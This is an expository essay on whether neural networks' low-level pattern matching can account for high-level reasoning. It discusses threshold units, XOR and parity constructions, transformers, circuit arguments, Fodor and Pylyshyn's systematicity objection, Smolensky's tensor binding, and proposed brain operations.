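# Can Low-Level Pattern Matching Account for High-Level Reasoning in Neural Networks?

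## What pattern matching, reasoning and neural networks mean here

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many units, or "neurons", that all do the same simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell in terms of propositional logic. Large networks of such units now write computer code and suggest medical diagnoses, tasks that people do by reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether the arithmetic in each unit explains how the networks perform these tasks.

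Some hold that low-level pattern matching can account for high-level reasoning, because reasoning breaks down into logic gates or pattern detectors and a neural network's units can build both. Others answer that brains also rely on operations such as routing information and grouping events in time, which these networks may perform only very inefficiently. The two sides often mean different things by the same words, especially "pattern matching".

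### The unit as a template detector

In standard notation, which Jurafsky and Martin (2024) use in *Speech and Language Processing*, a unit computes

y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w is a list of weights, one per input, and w·x is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … The constant b is the bias, and f is a simple nonlinear function. In their worked example, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, and the bias is 0.5, so w·x + b is 0.87. The sigmoid, an S-shaped f that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns that into 0.70. A simpler and very common choice of f is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

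Among input vectors of equal magnitude, w·x is largest when x points in the same direction as w. So the weights act as a stored template, w·x is a score for how well the input matches it, and the bias sets the threshold that the score must exceed. For example, a unit could read a strip of three pixels, each 0 (dark) or 1 (bright), with weights −1, 1, −1 and bias −0.5. The strip 0, 1, 0 gives 0.5. Every other strip gives a negative total, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the unit responds only to a lone bright pixel in the middle.

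Antikythera's *Unkneading*, part of an online book on intelligence, describes the weighted sum as a rudimentary kind of recognition, "template matching", and the nonlinearity as the step that turns a score into an approximate yes or no. Its example is a banana detector whose last unit takes 128 numbers as input from the layer below. Those numbers are the outputs of other detectors, so the last unit matches a template of features rather than pixels. Stacking detectors this way gives a low-level operation some chance of handling high-level matters.

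### Gates, layers and XOR

If f is a simple threshold, the unit outputs 1 when w·x + b is above 0 and 0 otherwise. With weights 1 and 1 and bias −1, w·x + b exceeds 0 only when both inputs are 1, so the unit is an AND gate. The same weights with bias 0 give an OR gate. A NOT gate has a single input, with weight −1 and bias 1. Infinitely many other weights and biases would compute the same functions.

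No single threshold unit can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969. The inputs 0, 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0. The two mixed inputs must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. The unit therefore outputs 1 for the inputs 1, 1, where XOR is 0.

Two layers are enough. Jurafsky and Martin take a solution from an earlier textbook with two ReLU units in the middle and one unit that combines them:

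XOR(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The middle columns are identical for 0, 1 and 1, 0, so the middle ("hidden") layer has merged two different inputs that have the same correct answer. A single straight cut then separates the yes cases from the no cases.

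A plain feedforward network is a stack of such layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds its biases and applies f. Without f, the stack would be equivalent to a single layer. Grosse, in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, writes three linear layers as W₃W₂W₁x and notes that one matrix W′ can replace the product.

The size of a network is its number of units, and its depth is the longest chain of units from input to output. The XOR network has size 3 and depth 2. Boolean circuits, which are loop-free arrangements of logic gates, are measured the same way, counting gates instead of units. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Because the number of layers is fixed, each forward pass has the same number of sequential steps, however hard the input is.

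### Four questions inside "account for"

A claim that such units account for reasoning can mean at least four things, and parity is a small enough problem to show how they differ. The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR is the parity of two bits.

A function is *expressible* if some setting of the weights computes it. Parity is expressible at any n, and one hidden layer is enough, as the textbook chapter *Breaking Through* notes.

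Is it *efficient*? That depends on the design, and the differences are enormous. Here are three networks for 16 bits:

| Design | How it works | Units | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | One detector for each 16-bit pattern with an odd number of ones, then one OR | 32,769 | 2 |
| Tree | XOR on pairs of bits, then on pairs of results, and so on | 45 | 8 |
| Counting | ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − …, where s is the sum of the bits | 17 | 2 |

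Each additional bit doubles the number of detectors in the lookup network but adds just one unit to the counting network. At 32 bits, the lookup network needs over two billion units, while the counting network needs 33.

A function is *learnable* if training can find weights that compute it. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, example by example, in whatever direction reduces the error. Parity is difficult to learn this way because partial knowledge doesn't help. If the bits are random, someone who knows 15 of the 16 still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer. The wiki entry *MLP* quotes a textbook's more general caution that one hidden layer can represent any function, but the layer may have to be infeasibly large and may fail to learn the function or to generalise correctly.

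The lookup network and the counting network give the same answers on all 65,536 possible inputs, so testing a finished network's answers cannot show which procedure it uses. Researchers have to examine the network's internals or hold back some inputs during training. A lookup network built only from patterns in its training data would fail on patterns missing from that data, while a counting network would still handle them correctly.

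Building an AND gate from a unit therefore answers only the question of expressibility. The parity case also shows that there is no simple contrast between pattern matching and computing. All three designs use the same weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, yet most people would call the lookup network a memoriser and the other two something better.

### Attention and chain of thought

Nearly all language models are transformers, a 2017 design that alternates feedforward layers with an operation called attention. The text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token's position has its own list of numbers. Attention uses these numbers to compute a query, a key and a value for each position. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of the other positions, scales the scores into fractions that add up to 1, and copies a mixture of the values into that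 position in those proportions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) compares attention to a key-value store, a database that returns whatever is stored under a matching label. In "Ana put the vase on the shelf and it fell", the position of "it" might take most of its mixture from the position of "vase".

A feedforward layer multiplies its inputs by weights that stay the same after training. An attention layer uses the input to compute how strongly to connect each pair of positions, so the connections vary from sentence to sentence. An argument about what plain feedforward networks can or cannot do efficiently may therefore not apply to transformers.

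Each forward pass of a language model produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes this way and reads back before it answers. The network's depth limits how many sequential steps one pass can perform, but the model can use more passes for a larger problem. To find the parity of 16 bits, for example, a model could write down the running parity after each bit, so that no pass would have to do more than one XOR.

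### What counts as reasoning, and as a pattern

Reasoning, as a working definition, means deriving a conclusion through intermediate steps that still hold when the content changes. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. This step depends on what "north of" means, not on Chicago, so it should work equally well if we replace Chicago with a painting on a wall.

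People do not always meet this standard. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models everyday scenarios of this kind, each with two possible answers. On compass directions, people chose correctly 64% of the time when the landmark was distant, such as a city, and 58% when it was a nearby object, such as a painting. The gap is small and the error ranges overlap a little, but 58% is not far above chance for a question whose logic is trivial. Lupyan had earlier found that many people who correctly judge that 798 is even still say it is "less even" than 400. An error that depends on content is evidence that a particular answer did not come from content-free steps, but it cannot by itself distinguish machines from people.

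"Pattern matching" has a wider range of meanings. In its narrow sense, it is a criticism. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) contrasts it with flexible reasoning and uses it to mean retrieving responses from training based on surface features. In support, it cites earlier findings that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and that small formatting changes can shift accuracy drastically. Because "glass" and "break" often occur together, a model that matched patterns in this sense would predict that a falling glass breaks.

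Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, use "pattern matching" as praise. They replaced the content words of ordinary texts with random nonsense, keeping the grammatical words, the word order and endings such as -ing, and asked language models to translate the result into English. One text was a sports item from the day of the test, so it could not have been in the training data. From "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards". It also named the wrong teams and turned seven years of mediocrity into years of steady growth. Association between familiar words cannot explain the success, since the key words were new. The model matched the arrangement of the words, and also used the numbers and a good deal of knowledge about American football. The evidence consists of two illustrative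 texts, and the success rate has not yet been measured.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives a broader case of this, describing such models as completing patterns. One pattern turns XiY and XaY into XuY, so that "crick, crack" leads to "cruck", whatever letters stand for X and Y. The paper includes solving reasoning problems with a chain-of-thought prompt among the uses of this ability. But a pattern whose slots take any content is very close to a rule. If patterns can be that abstract, saying that a model "only matches patterns" rules out hardly anything, and it is more useful to ask which patterns the model has learned.

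*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) also gives a definition of pattern matching, one strict enough to use in proofs. It considers inputs of three tokens, where one hidden function combines the first two tokens and a second combines the result with the third. Suppose that in the training data the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) always lead to the same output when the third token is the same. A learner may then treat the pairs as interchangeable and swap one for the other in new inputs. The paper defines pattern matching as generalisation by such swaps. The inputs that swaps can reach from the training data are its "coverage", and handling any other input requires a different mechanism.

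Small transformers trained on tasks of this form, with 50 possible tokens, stayed at about 1 in 50 accuracy on inputs outside the coverage, which is chance. No learner could have done better, because the hidden functions were random tables whose missing entries can't be inferred. The results inside the coverage are more informative. A single shared context is enough in principle to justify a swap, but the models learned slowly when only one context supported it and much faster when many did.

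### Percepts and concepts

The writer Sarah Constantin stated the doubt about such networks early and clearly in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (2017), a few months before the transformer appeared. She distinguished percepts from concepts. A percept is a cluster of data points that are similar by some measure, such as all the images close to a given stick figure. A concept is a type of object that stays the same when the raw data changes. For example, "man" should still pick out the same things if the images change from 64 by 64 pixels to 128 by 128.

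Constantin tied concepts to predicate logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". "All men are mortal" needs a stable category of men, and it isn't equivalent to any list of statements about individuals such as Socrates and Plato. She argued that neural networks are simplified probability models. Nobody knew a coherent and general way to assign probabilities to statements of predicate logic, so nobody knew how to do it with neural networks either. She expected human-level AI to need a conceptual breakthrough and not just larger versions of existing systems. But she allowed that feedforward networks might be a restricted setting in which the problem is easier. She also admitted that she no longer knew what concepts were, and had come to think that her earlier account described "high-level percepts".

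A critic on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, objected that the essay offered little evidence. The critic argued that training might still find concepts that researchers could not write down as mathematics, asked for tasks that would count as proof of concept learning if a network solved them, and pointed to some surprising cases. In one image generator, adding a list of numbers to a face's internal code put glasses on the face without changing the rest. Another network had identified the rotation of a head from flat pictures. A third, trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, contained a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. Another participant found the last case unremarkable, since a reviewer's mood helps to predict the next words, and thought that such a feature proved useful elsewhere largely by luck.

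The examples count against the idea that networks form only clusters of similar-looking pixels. But they fall short of what Constantin asked for, because a "glasses" direction in a space of images could be a very good high-level percept, and it doesn't justify any statement about all men. Her own argument has a different gap. She draws a conclusion about what training is unlikely to find from what researchers know how to design, and the parity example shows that these are separate questions. Neither side had a test to distinguish a sufficiently abstract percept from a concept.

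## The view that reasoning is built from circuits of pattern detectors

Constantin started from what networks seemed to learn and doubted that it included concepts. The opposing view starts from logic gates and works upwards. As a numbered argument, it runs:

1. Reasoning is computation. If someone can reach a conclusion from given information, so can a step-by-step procedure.
2. For any computation with a fixed input size and a limited number of steps, there is a Boolean circuit that gives the same answers.
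3. Threshold units can build every Boolean circuit, because they can build AND, OR and NOT gates.
4. Therefore a large enough network of threshold units, each of them a pattern detector, can reason.

Premises 2 and 3 are mathematical. Premise 1 is philosophical, but the best-known critics of the view accept it and object to the view on other grounds. The conclusion covers only what a network can express, not how much computation this takes or whether training can achieve it.

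### Nerve cells as propositions

McCulloch and Pitts (1943) gave the first version of this argument, for brains, in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They assumed that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, and that it fires when a fixed number of its incoming connections are active at nearly the same moment, unless an inhibitory connection is also active. They also assumed that the wiring never changes and that a signal takes one unit of time to pass between cells. Under these assumptions, the proposition "this cell fires at time t" is true exactly when some logical combination of propositions about earlier firings is true.

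Their first theorem is that every net without loops can be described by such a formula. The second is the converse, that every formula of this kind describes some net. The formulas must be false when all the statements in them are false, because in this model no cell fires without input. A net can therefore compute "A and not B" but not "not B" alone. Units in modern networks avoid this restriction because they have a bias.

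The paper's example is an illusion of touch. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, while a longer touch produces only a feeling of cold. In the net, the "heat" cell fires at time t if the heat receptor fired at t − 1, or if the cold receptor fired at t − 3 but not at t − 2. The "cold" cell fires at t if the cold receptor fired at both t − 2 and t − 1. Apart from the two receptors, this takes four cells: one that delays the cold signal, one that detects that the cold has stopped, and one for each sensation. (The formula doesn't quite fit the illusion. It also makes the heat cell fire once after a long touch ends.)

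Nets with loops are harder to analyse because activity can circulate in them indefinitely, so a cell may respond to something that happened arbitrarily long ago. McCulloch and Pitts remarked that a net with a tape to read and write can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules. A net with loops but no tape can compute only some of what a Turing machine can.

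They concluded from this that the fundamental relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic. This claim goes well beyond what the theorems support, and two of their own remarks count against it. To handle learning, they replaced nets that change with equivalent imaginary nets that don't, and they warned that neither of them took this "formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They also pointed out that many different nets fit any sample of behaviour, although only one is in the person's head.

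The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland repeated premise 3 in 1986, during a revival of neural networks that they helped lead: "one can make an arbitrary computational machine out of linear threshold units". Fodor and Pylyshyn quote this sentence without disputing it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a classic attack on that revival.

### Unrolling a computation

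Premise 2 rests on a construction called unrolling. Suppose a Turing machine starts at the left end of its tape and runs for T steps. Its head moves at most one cell per step, so it can reach at most T + 1 cells. For each cell, a circuit can use a few bits to record the symbol there, whether the head is there and, if so, which internal state the machine is in. A cell's bits at the next step depend only on the current bits of that cell and its two neighbours, so a small circuit of c gates can compute them, where c depends on the machine but not on T.

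The full circuit has one copy of the small circuit for every cell at every step, or about a million copies for 1,000 steps. It needs about c·T² gates, and its depth grows in proportion to T. In 1979, Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer published a smaller design whose size grows only as T log T.

So a circuit needs only moderately more operations than a program to carry out a bounded computation. But the circuit needs new gates every time the program would repeat an instruction. Its input size is also fixed, so a circuit for adding 16-digit numbers can't add longer ones, whereas a single Turing machine can add numbers of any length.

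### Most functions have no small circuit

"Large enough" in the conclusion can mean impossibly large. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, and a function can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. In a circuit of s two-input gates, each gate is one of 16 types and takes its two inputs from at most s + n places, so there are at most (16(s + n)²)^s such circuits. If s is much smaller than 2ⁿ/n, there aren't enough circuits for all the functions. Claude Shannon used a similar count in 1949 to show that most n-bit functions need about 2ⁿ/n gates.

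For instance, most ways of sorting black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels (100 bits) into two classes would need about 10²⁸ gates. Threshold units accept many inputs at once, so fewer units may be enough, but the number of weights must still grow at about the same rate. For networks that compute many Boolean functions at once, *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) claims an exact relation of this sort between the number of parameters and the set of features the network can compute with little error.

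The count weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because a typical function in Shannon's sense is a random table of answers with no regularity, and nobody would call filling it in a reasoning task. A procedure that solves a task in T steps can always be unrolled into a circuit of roughly T log T gates. Poggio (2026) builds a theory of deep learning on this point. *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* is a draft written with the help of the language models Gemini and ChatGPT. In it, he argues that any efficiently computable function must be "sparsely compositional", meaning that it breaks down into small functions that each take only a few inputs. He calls the existence of small circuits for such functions tautological, which is fair, since a circuit is already a breakdown into small functions.

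So premise 1 has to be that reasoning is *efficient* computation. Evidence from brains gives this some support. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, and people recognise a word in well under a second, so recognition can take at most about 100 steps in a row. Fodor and Pylyshyn report this "hundred step" argument from earlier work. But recognising a word is not reasoning, and a long proof may take someone weeks.

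A critic can't easily use Shannon's result against a particular task either, because it shows that most functions are hard without identifying any of them. For NP problems, which include most puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, the best proven lower bounds on circuit size are only a small multiple of n, so every one of these problems might still have a small circuit.

### The trained network as a circuit

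More recent versions of the argument no longer involve nerve cells. In these versions, a trained network is itself a Boolean circuit, and deep learning is a way of searching for useful circuits. The main evidence is that engineers can often store a network's weights with much less precision, sometimes as small integers, and lose little performance. If the network depended on finely graded quantities, reducing the precision should ruin its performance. On this account, smooth quantities matter only during training, which has to improve the weights in small steps.

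That is correct, but it is also true of every program on a digital computer. A single unit corresponds to many gates, since multiplying just one 16-bit input by a 16-bit weight takes about 1,400 gates by the schoolbook method. The claim is interesting if it means that tasks such as translating a text or writing a program have circuits small enough to fit in a computer, and that training can find them. Researchers have found simple examples in trained networks, such as the AND, OR and XOR circuits over visual features that *Zoom In* describes.

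A short program that runs for many steps becomes a huge circuit when unrolled, so the billions of weights in a language model don't rule out a simple algorithm for reasoning. They don't show that one exists either, because there may be a good circuit for inputs of one particular size even if no efficient procedure works for all sizes.

### A worked example: chaining rules

Take five propositions, p, q, r, s and t, and three rules:

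- p and q give r
- r gives s
- s and p give t

Each round of inference takes two layers. The first has an AND unit for each rule, which outputs 1 if all the rule's conditions are true. The second has an OR unit for each proposition, which outputs 1 if the proposition was already true or if a rule has just produced it. With p and q as the starting facts, the values are:

| | p | q | r | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
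| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deriving t takes three rounds, because the second rule can't apply until r is derived and the third can't apply until s is derived. With three AND units and five OR units per round, the network has 24 units and a depth of 6.

Every unit here is a template detector. For example, the AND unit for the third rule detects "s and p together". Yet the network as a whole performs deductions rather than looking up memorised answers, since the same 24 units give the correct results for all 32 combinations of starting facts. If only s and p are true at the start, the network derives t in the first round. If only q is true, it derives nothing new.

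The method also takes little computation. With 1,000 propositions and 5,000 rules, each round takes 6,000 units. At most 1,000 rounds can add anything, so 6 million units are always enough.

However, the rules are part of the wiring, so the network would need new units or new weights to use a new rule, whereas a person can use one as soon as they hear it. A designer could let the network take rules as input by adding an AND unit for every rule it might receive and switching on the ones in force. But with 1,000 propositions, this would require about 500 million units for the rules with two conditions and one conclusion.

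### The cost of variables

The same difficulty is worse for rules with variables, such as "if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z". The rule holds for any three objects. A plain feedforward network of the kind above has no x, y or z, so it needs a separate proposition for each pair of objects ("the vase is above the table") and a separate AND unit for each triple. With 100 objects there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 triples, so one short rule becomes about a million copies of the same AND unit:

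| Objects | AND units per round, rule with 3 variables | AND units per round, rule with 4 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 720 | 5,040 |
| 100 | 970,200 | 94,109,400 |
| 1,000 | 997,002,000 | 994,010,994,000 |

That count covers only one round. Suppose the objects form a single tower, and the input specifies only which object sits directly on which. The longest chain the network has worked out can double in each round, so connecting the top to the bottom takes seven rounds and nearly 7 million AND units.

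A million units is not many for a modern network, and an ordinary program would also have to check about a million triples. But the network has to store the rule 970,200 times, while the program stores it once and applies it by variable binding. This means temporarily attaching a value to a role, so that x is the vase now and the lamp a moment later. If training had to set each of the network's copies separately, it would need examples that covered every triple, and a copy set wrongly would cause errors on its triple even if the network applied "above" correctly everywhere else. A designer can avoid this by making many units share the same weights, and attention is one way to apply a single stored rule to many objects.

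### The psychological version

Some psychologists make a claim about people rather than about possible networks. Studdiford and Lupyan quote Margolis, who wrote in 1990 that cognition is "built out of sequences of patterned responses to cues". They trace a similar view to 1986 work by Rumelhart and colleagues. On this view, a neural network solves problems by relating an input to known patterns, and this is not a shortcut for when proper reasoning is too hard.

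Multiplication on paper illustrates this. To multiply 48 by 7, someone sees the 8 and the 7, recalls 56, writes down the 6 and carries the 5. The page now shows a 4, a 7 and a small 5, which prompt "28" and then "33", and the answer is 336. Each step is a response to a familiar sight. The logic of the method lies in the order of the steps, which the marks on the page help to maintain. Studdiford and Lupyan also note that people who succeed at syllogisms and arithmetic often rely on diagrams or learned written procedures.

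On Margolis's account, the cue is the whole situation, including details that don't matter logically, so people should reason better about some subjects than about others, as they did with the compass directions in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment. The circuit argument doesn't predict this, because an AND unit treats its two inputs the same way whatever they stand for. Studdiford and Lupyan think that being sensitive to such details is usually an advantage. In everyday life, what follows from an event tends to depend on exactly which things are involved, and a rule that ignores them would often be wrong.

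But people can also recheck an answer and see that it doesn't follow, as Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge. A supporter of Margolis could say that this is just another response to a cue. However, if every mental act counts as a response to a cue, no behaviour could be evidence against the theory. To make it testable, its supporters have to specify in advance which details will change people's answers.

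### Does the argument prove too much?

Premises 2 and 3 apply to every digital computer. Payroll software runs on logic gates, and an engineer could in principle replace each gate with one or more threshold units. It would follow that the software calculates wages by matching patterns, but that would not explain how it calculates them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the parts of a system need not resemble the system. Their example is the VAX, a popular minicomputer of the time. Like a brain, it is a network of threshold-like elements through which excitation spreads, but at the level where it handles data, it is an ordinary computer that follows a stored program. They compare the mistake of assuming otherwise to that of the Roman poet Lucretius, who thought that hooks held atoms together.

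This is a good objection to the argument as an *explanation* of reasoning, but the argument still holds as a reply to the claim that a network can't reason because each of its units only matches a template. A computer can run a payroll even though each of its logic gates only performs a simple operation on bits.

The weights of a neural network also differ from the transistors of a VAX in that training changes the weights, while rewriting the payroll software leaves the transistors and their connections as they were. A list of the templates might therefore describe what the network has learned, and not just what it is made of. Whether it does depends on the network. In the rule-chaining network, each AND unit's template is one of the rules, so the list explains everything. In a network that imitates a VAX gate by gate, the list would explain almost nothing, and the program would be more informative.

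### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main objection starts from what they call the systematicity of thought, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Similarly, no native speaker knows how to say one of these sentences but not the other. That could easily happen if people learned their language from a phrase book, since learning one phrase doesn't teach anyone the next.

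Symbols explain this well. The written expression "A & B" contains the expression "A", so a machine can use one rule to turn "P & Q" into "P", whatever P and Q are. Likewise, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts in a different order, so a system that can build one can build the other. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticise, one node stands for "A & B" and another for "A", and the first excites the second. The first node has no parts, so a network could have a node for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". It could also infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or make the inference only under some arbitrary condition, such as when it learned the premises.

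The million-unit network has this weakness. Its AND units are independent, so a designer could delete the one for the vase, the table and the floor without affecting any other. The designer could also include them all, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a theory of the mind has to explain why the set is always complete in nature.

*Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are not an adequate theory of thought, but if they explain it by implementing a symbol system (a "language of thought"), they are not an alternative to such a system.

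The argument at the start of this section is compatible with the second half of the dilemma, because its conclusion is that a network can reason, and a network that implements a symbol system does reason. Fodor and Pylyshyn are arguing against the stronger claim that the mind has no symbol system at all. The dilemma also challenges Margolis's view, but supporters of that view can respond differently, by denying that human inference is as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn assume. The errors about compass directions support this response only a little. People who give the wrong answer about a painting to the north still understand the question, and the claim about John and Mary concerns what people can think, not how often they are right.

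The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma by giving networks structured representations that are not ordinary symbols. He first argued that the parts of a thought change with their context. For example, the representation of coffee that distinguishes "can with coffee" from "can without coffee" would differ from the one that distinguishes "tree with coffee" from "tree without coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an example of inference. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. But if "slower than" means something slightly different each time, it is hard to see why the conclusion must follow.

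Smolensky's fuller reply, which he published in 1990, was a method called tensor product binding. Each thing and each role has its own list of numbers. To put a thing in a role, the network multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second, which gives a grid. It then adds up the grids for the whole sentence. Suppose that John is (1, 0), Mary is (0, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1):

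| Sentence | Grid for the lover | Grid for the loved one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1, 1 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 1, −1 | 1, 1 / 1, −1 |
| Mary loves John | 0, 0 / 1, 1 | 1, −1 / 0, 0 | 1, −1 / 1, 1 |

The slash separates the two rows of a grid. To find the lover, the network adds the two numbers in each row and halves the result. This gives (1, 0), which is John, for the first sentence and (0, 1), which is Mary, for the second. To find the loved one, it subtracts the second number in each row from the first and halves the result. These are weighted sums with fixed weights, so a single layer of ordinary units can compute them, and the same weights work for any pair of people. The network doesn't have a separate node for each sentence, so no one can forget to include one.

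The drawback is the size of the grid. If things have lists of 100 numbers and roles have lists of 10, a simple sentence takes a grid of 1,000 numbers. Putting that sentence inside another one ("Ana believes that John loves Mary") multiplies the size by 10, as does each further level of nesting.

*Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes two standard requirements for a complex symbol: it must have other symbols as parts, and its meaning must depend on theirs, as the meaning of "Mary loves John" depends on that of "loves". Smolensky's grid meets the second requirement, but Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that it fails the first. All four numbers in the sum belong to the sentence as a whole, and none is a separate symbol for John that could cause anything. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the method permits systematic thought without guaranteeing it.

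That standard is too strict, because symbol systems don't meet it either. A programmer can easily write a grammar in which "John" may appear only before the verb. Such a system has symbols with parts, yet it can express "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Symbols and Smolensky's method both make systematicity easy to obtain. Chater and Oaksford (1990) reached a related conclusion in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*. They argued that the two sides could not really be disagreeing about whether thoughts have structure, because researchers had already made many attempts to build structured representations into neural networks.

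For a long time, the strongest support for Fodor and Pylyshyn was the limited practical success of neural networks. As late as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that the networks' successes were mostly in "various forms of pattern recognition", and that there were principled reasons why they could not explain structured thinking. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, contrasts this remark with networks that win at chess and Go and solve Mathematical Olympiad problems. He thinks it is still debatable how well these networks capture the systematic side of thought, but that learning from statistical patterns, which Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a serious limitation, has proved very powerful. He also stresses that the successes depend on particular designs, such as the transformer, that go far beyond what earlier associationists imagined. The successes are therefore much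 better evidence about networks with attention than about plain feedforward ones.

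## The view that brains use operations these networks perform inefficiently

A proof that a network can compute something doesn't guarantee that the network is small enough to build. The lookup design for parity works in principle for any number of bits, but at 300 bits it needs about 10⁹⁰ detectors, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Critics of the circuit view can therefore accept all its premises and still doubt that networks of weighted sums will reason. They suggest that the brain has efficient, built-in ways to perform certain operations, such as sending information along a path that depends on the current input, or treating events that happen close together as one event. A network without these operations would have to imitate them with huge numbers of template detectors.

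To make this case for a particular operation, a critic has to show that reasoning depends on it and that every way of building it from weighted sums is inefficient. The second part is difficult because an efficient design is easy to overlook. For example, a network can compute parity efficiently by counting the ones in its input and checking whether the total is odd, but someone who hasn't thought of counting may conclude that no efficient design exists.

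### Three kinds of inefficiency

A network might need, say, 1,000 times as many operations as the brain's method, whatever the size of the problem. This is a constant factor, and faster hardware can eventually make up for it. It is much worse if the ratio grows with the size of the input:

| Input size n | Efficient method (n² operations) | Constant factor (1,000 × n²) | Exponential growth (2ⁿ) |
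|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 900 | 900,000 | about 1 billion |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 million | about 10³⁰ |

At n = 10, the exponential method needs about one-hundredth as many operations as the one with the constant factor. At n = 100, a computer that performs a billion billion operations per second would take about 40,000 years to run the exponential method. Tests on small problems can therefore favour a method that is far too slow for large ones.

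A network can also use training data inefficiently. Even if it is small and fast once trained, it may need far more examples than a person does. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, explain such differences by the assumptions built into a learner. A learner that assumes more about the world needs to learn less from examples but can solve fewer problems. They cite a theorem that no algorithm can be efficient at every problem, and study the brain to learn which assumptions suit the problems that people are good at.

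The unrolling construction limits the objection about growth, because it needs only on the order of T log T gates to run T steps. For a billion steps, that is about 30 gates per step, times a constant. Any exponential growth must therefore come from a restriction on the network, such as too few layers, or from the difficulty of training it.

### A catalogue of neural operations

In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) questioned whether the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, repeats a single "canonical" circuit everywhere, as many neuroscientists have supposed. They wrote that after nearly four decades there was still no consensus about what the circuit was or whether it existed, and little evidence that a uniform design could account for language or abstract thought.

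They proposed instead that the cortex combines many different operations, like the basic instructions of a microprocessor. A companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, lists ten of them. This is a shortened version with one proposed mechanism for each:

| Operation | A proposed mechanism | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid classification of what is seen | Layers of feature-detecting cells | Visual system |
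| Recognising patterns in space and time | Signals up and down a hierarchy of areas | Sensory areas |
| Efficient coding of inputs | Competition between neighbouring cells | Sensory and other systems |
| Working memory | Activity that sustains itself in loops | Prefrontal cortex |
| Decision making | Cells that inhibit one another until one group wins | Prefrontal cortex |
| Routing | Inhibition that blocks some inputs and not others | Many areas |
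| Gain control | Dividing a cell's response by the activity around it | Many areas |
| Putting events in sequence | Chains in which each group of cells triggers the next | Language and motor areas |
| Representing and transforming variables | Populations of cells that jointly encode a quantity | Motor and higher areas |
| Variable binding | Activity in one area that serves as a pointer to another | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia |

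(The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for planning. The basal ganglia are structures deep inside the brain that help to select actions.)

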